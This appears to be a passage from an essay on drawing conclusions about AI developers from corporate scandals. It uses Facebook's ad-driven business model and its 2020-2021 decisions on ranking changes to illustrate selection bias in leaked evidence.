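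Suppose, hypothetically, that ten companies study the harm their products do and five of them bury the results. If leaks occur at four of those five and at only one of the others, the public would know about five companies, four of which had buried their results. People might then conclude that 80% of companies bury unwelcome findings, when the true figure is half. This bias is hard to avoid with any collection of scandals, and it affects the evidence on AI developers too.

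Facebook also had features that AI developers may not share. Its founder could not be outvoted, it earned nearly all its money from advertising, and much of its trouble came from American party politics. An AI developer that sells subscriptions to businesses has to please different customers. If it starts selling advertisements, as OpenAI has, the evidence on ranking and engagement becomes more relevant to it.

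Facebook's executives responded differently to similar findings. In 2020 they removed downstream MSI from health and civic posts but refused to remove it from everything else. They also rejected a change to political posts that year, then adopted much of it in 2021, after the Capitol riot. Someone who knew about only some of these decisions would have formed an opinion of the company that depended heavily on which ones they were. The same problem arises when someone judges an AI developer by its response to one finding.
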